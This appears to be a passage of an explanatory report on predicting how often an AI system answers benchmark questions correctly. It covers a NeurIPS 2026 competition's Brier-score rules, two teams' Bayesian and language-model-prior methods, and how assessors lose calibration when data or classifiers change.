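A competition run by the Stanford lab AIMS at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tests how quickly predictions improve as a new system's answers are revealed. Under the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a program receives a description of an AI system and a question from a hidden benchmark, and outputs the probability that the system will answer correctly. AIMS then reveals up to 31 of the system's marked answers to other questions from the same benchmark.

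AIMS computes the Brier score after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed answers. The scores at 0 and 31 have a weight of 0.1 each and the others 0.2 each, so half the total weight falls on predictions made with at most three answers. AIMS averages the results over all pairs of system and benchmark, weighting each pair equally. It reports ECE only as a diagnostic, because the estimate is sensitive to the number of cases. The deadline for code was 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. No final ranking had appeared by early December.

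Two teams have described their entries. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, ignore the text of the question. They start from a success rate m based on public results and treat it as worth two answers. After n revealed answers, s of them correct, the prediction is

(2m + s) / (2 + n).

It is 0.64 when m = 0.6 and two of three answers are correct. This method scored 0.188 overall in its one online run, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5.

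On public data, the method's Brier score fell from 0.253 with no answers to 0.174 with 31, and its ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.06. At each stage, the method gives every question in a benchmark the same probability, so it can't help a user decide which of a system's answers to reject. Its lowest possible Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of systems and benchmarks, where p is the system's success rate on the benchmark. Judging by the score with 31 answers, that minimum is roughly 0.17, and a method would have to give different probabilities to questions in the same benchmark to score lower.

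The public results did not help on average. Starting from m = 0.5 for every system gave an overall score of 0.1996 on the same data, slightly better than 0.2003 with the fitted rates. The weight given to the starting rate mattered more. When Ergun and colleagues treated the fitted rate as worth 32 answers instead of two, the score rose to 0.229, because 31 real answers could not outweigh a poor starting rate.

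In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) get the starting rate from a language model. They give Claude Opus 5.5 the system's name, a few facts about it and some sample questions, and ask what share of the benchmark the system will answer correctly. They then move this estimate a quarter of the way toward 0.5, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes a first prediction of 0.8, and give the result the same weight as four answers.

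In five trial runs covering 39 pairs, the estimate made before any answer had a Brier score of 0.199 (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227), compared with 0.250 for always predicting 0.5. The estimate lowered the error on 33 of the 39 pairs. In simulations, its benefit faded after about seven answers.

Base rates can also distort comparisons between trial runs. The five runs with the estimate averaged 0.177 overall, worse than the 0.162 average of three earlier runs without it. But the runs with the estimate also scored worse after 31 answers (0.167 against 0.131), when a starting rate has little influence. AIMS draws new systems and benchmarks for each trial, and the later runs probably drew pairs with success rates closer to one half. Because the draws differ, trial scores from different teams are not comparable, but the final evaluation uses the same test cases for every team.

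Claude's estimates of system accuracy were better than its ratings of question difficulty. On four of five large benchmarks, the estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences in accuracy between systems, while the ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The estimates were weaker for systems released after Claude's training data ended. On one public table of results, Claude's advantage over ranking systems by release date fell from 16 percentage points to 8 for these newer systems.

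### When the data or the classifier changes

An assessor learns how often one version of a classifier succeeds on one population of cases. Its probabilities can become wrong when the mix of cases changes, even if the classifier stays the same. In the earlier example, assessor B output 0.95 for both history and law questions. If users start asking only law questions, which the classifier gets right 91% of the time, the error rate on cases given 0.95 rises from 5% to 9%. An assessor that had learned separate rates for history and law would stay calibrated.

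Better features do not help if the success probabilities change. In a recession, more borrowers may default on loans whose applications look the same as before. A classifier that predicts repayment will then be wrong more often, and an assessor trained on earlier results cannot detect the change.

Replacing the classifier can cause both kinds of error at once. *100 instances is all you need* points out that companies such as OpenAI retire old language models, which forces developers to switch. Smaller changes can matter too. AIMS treats a model as a different system if its reasoning setting or the software that runs it changes.

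The raw Brier score can hide the damage. Suppose an update makes B's base classifier right on 93% of easy cases and 87% of hard ones, instead of 95% and 65%, while B still outputs 0.95 and 0.65. B's Brier score improves from 0.1375 to 0.1135, but a constant output of 0.90 would now do better, scoring 0.09. B's skill score has fallen from 0.14 to −0.26, and its low outputs would send many good answers to review. Recalibration can repair B because the classifier still does better on easy cases than on hard ones. If the update had reversed that order, the usual recalibration methods could not repair B, because they preserve the order of its outputs.

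Repairing an assessor requires new labels, but if people review only the rejected answers, all of those labels come from cases where the assessor's output was low. They can show that the assessor has become too cautious, but not that it has become overconfident about the answers it accepts. The developer therefore also needs to label a random sample of accepted answers. With a sample of 200 and a true success rate of 95%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 90% but not a fall to 94%.
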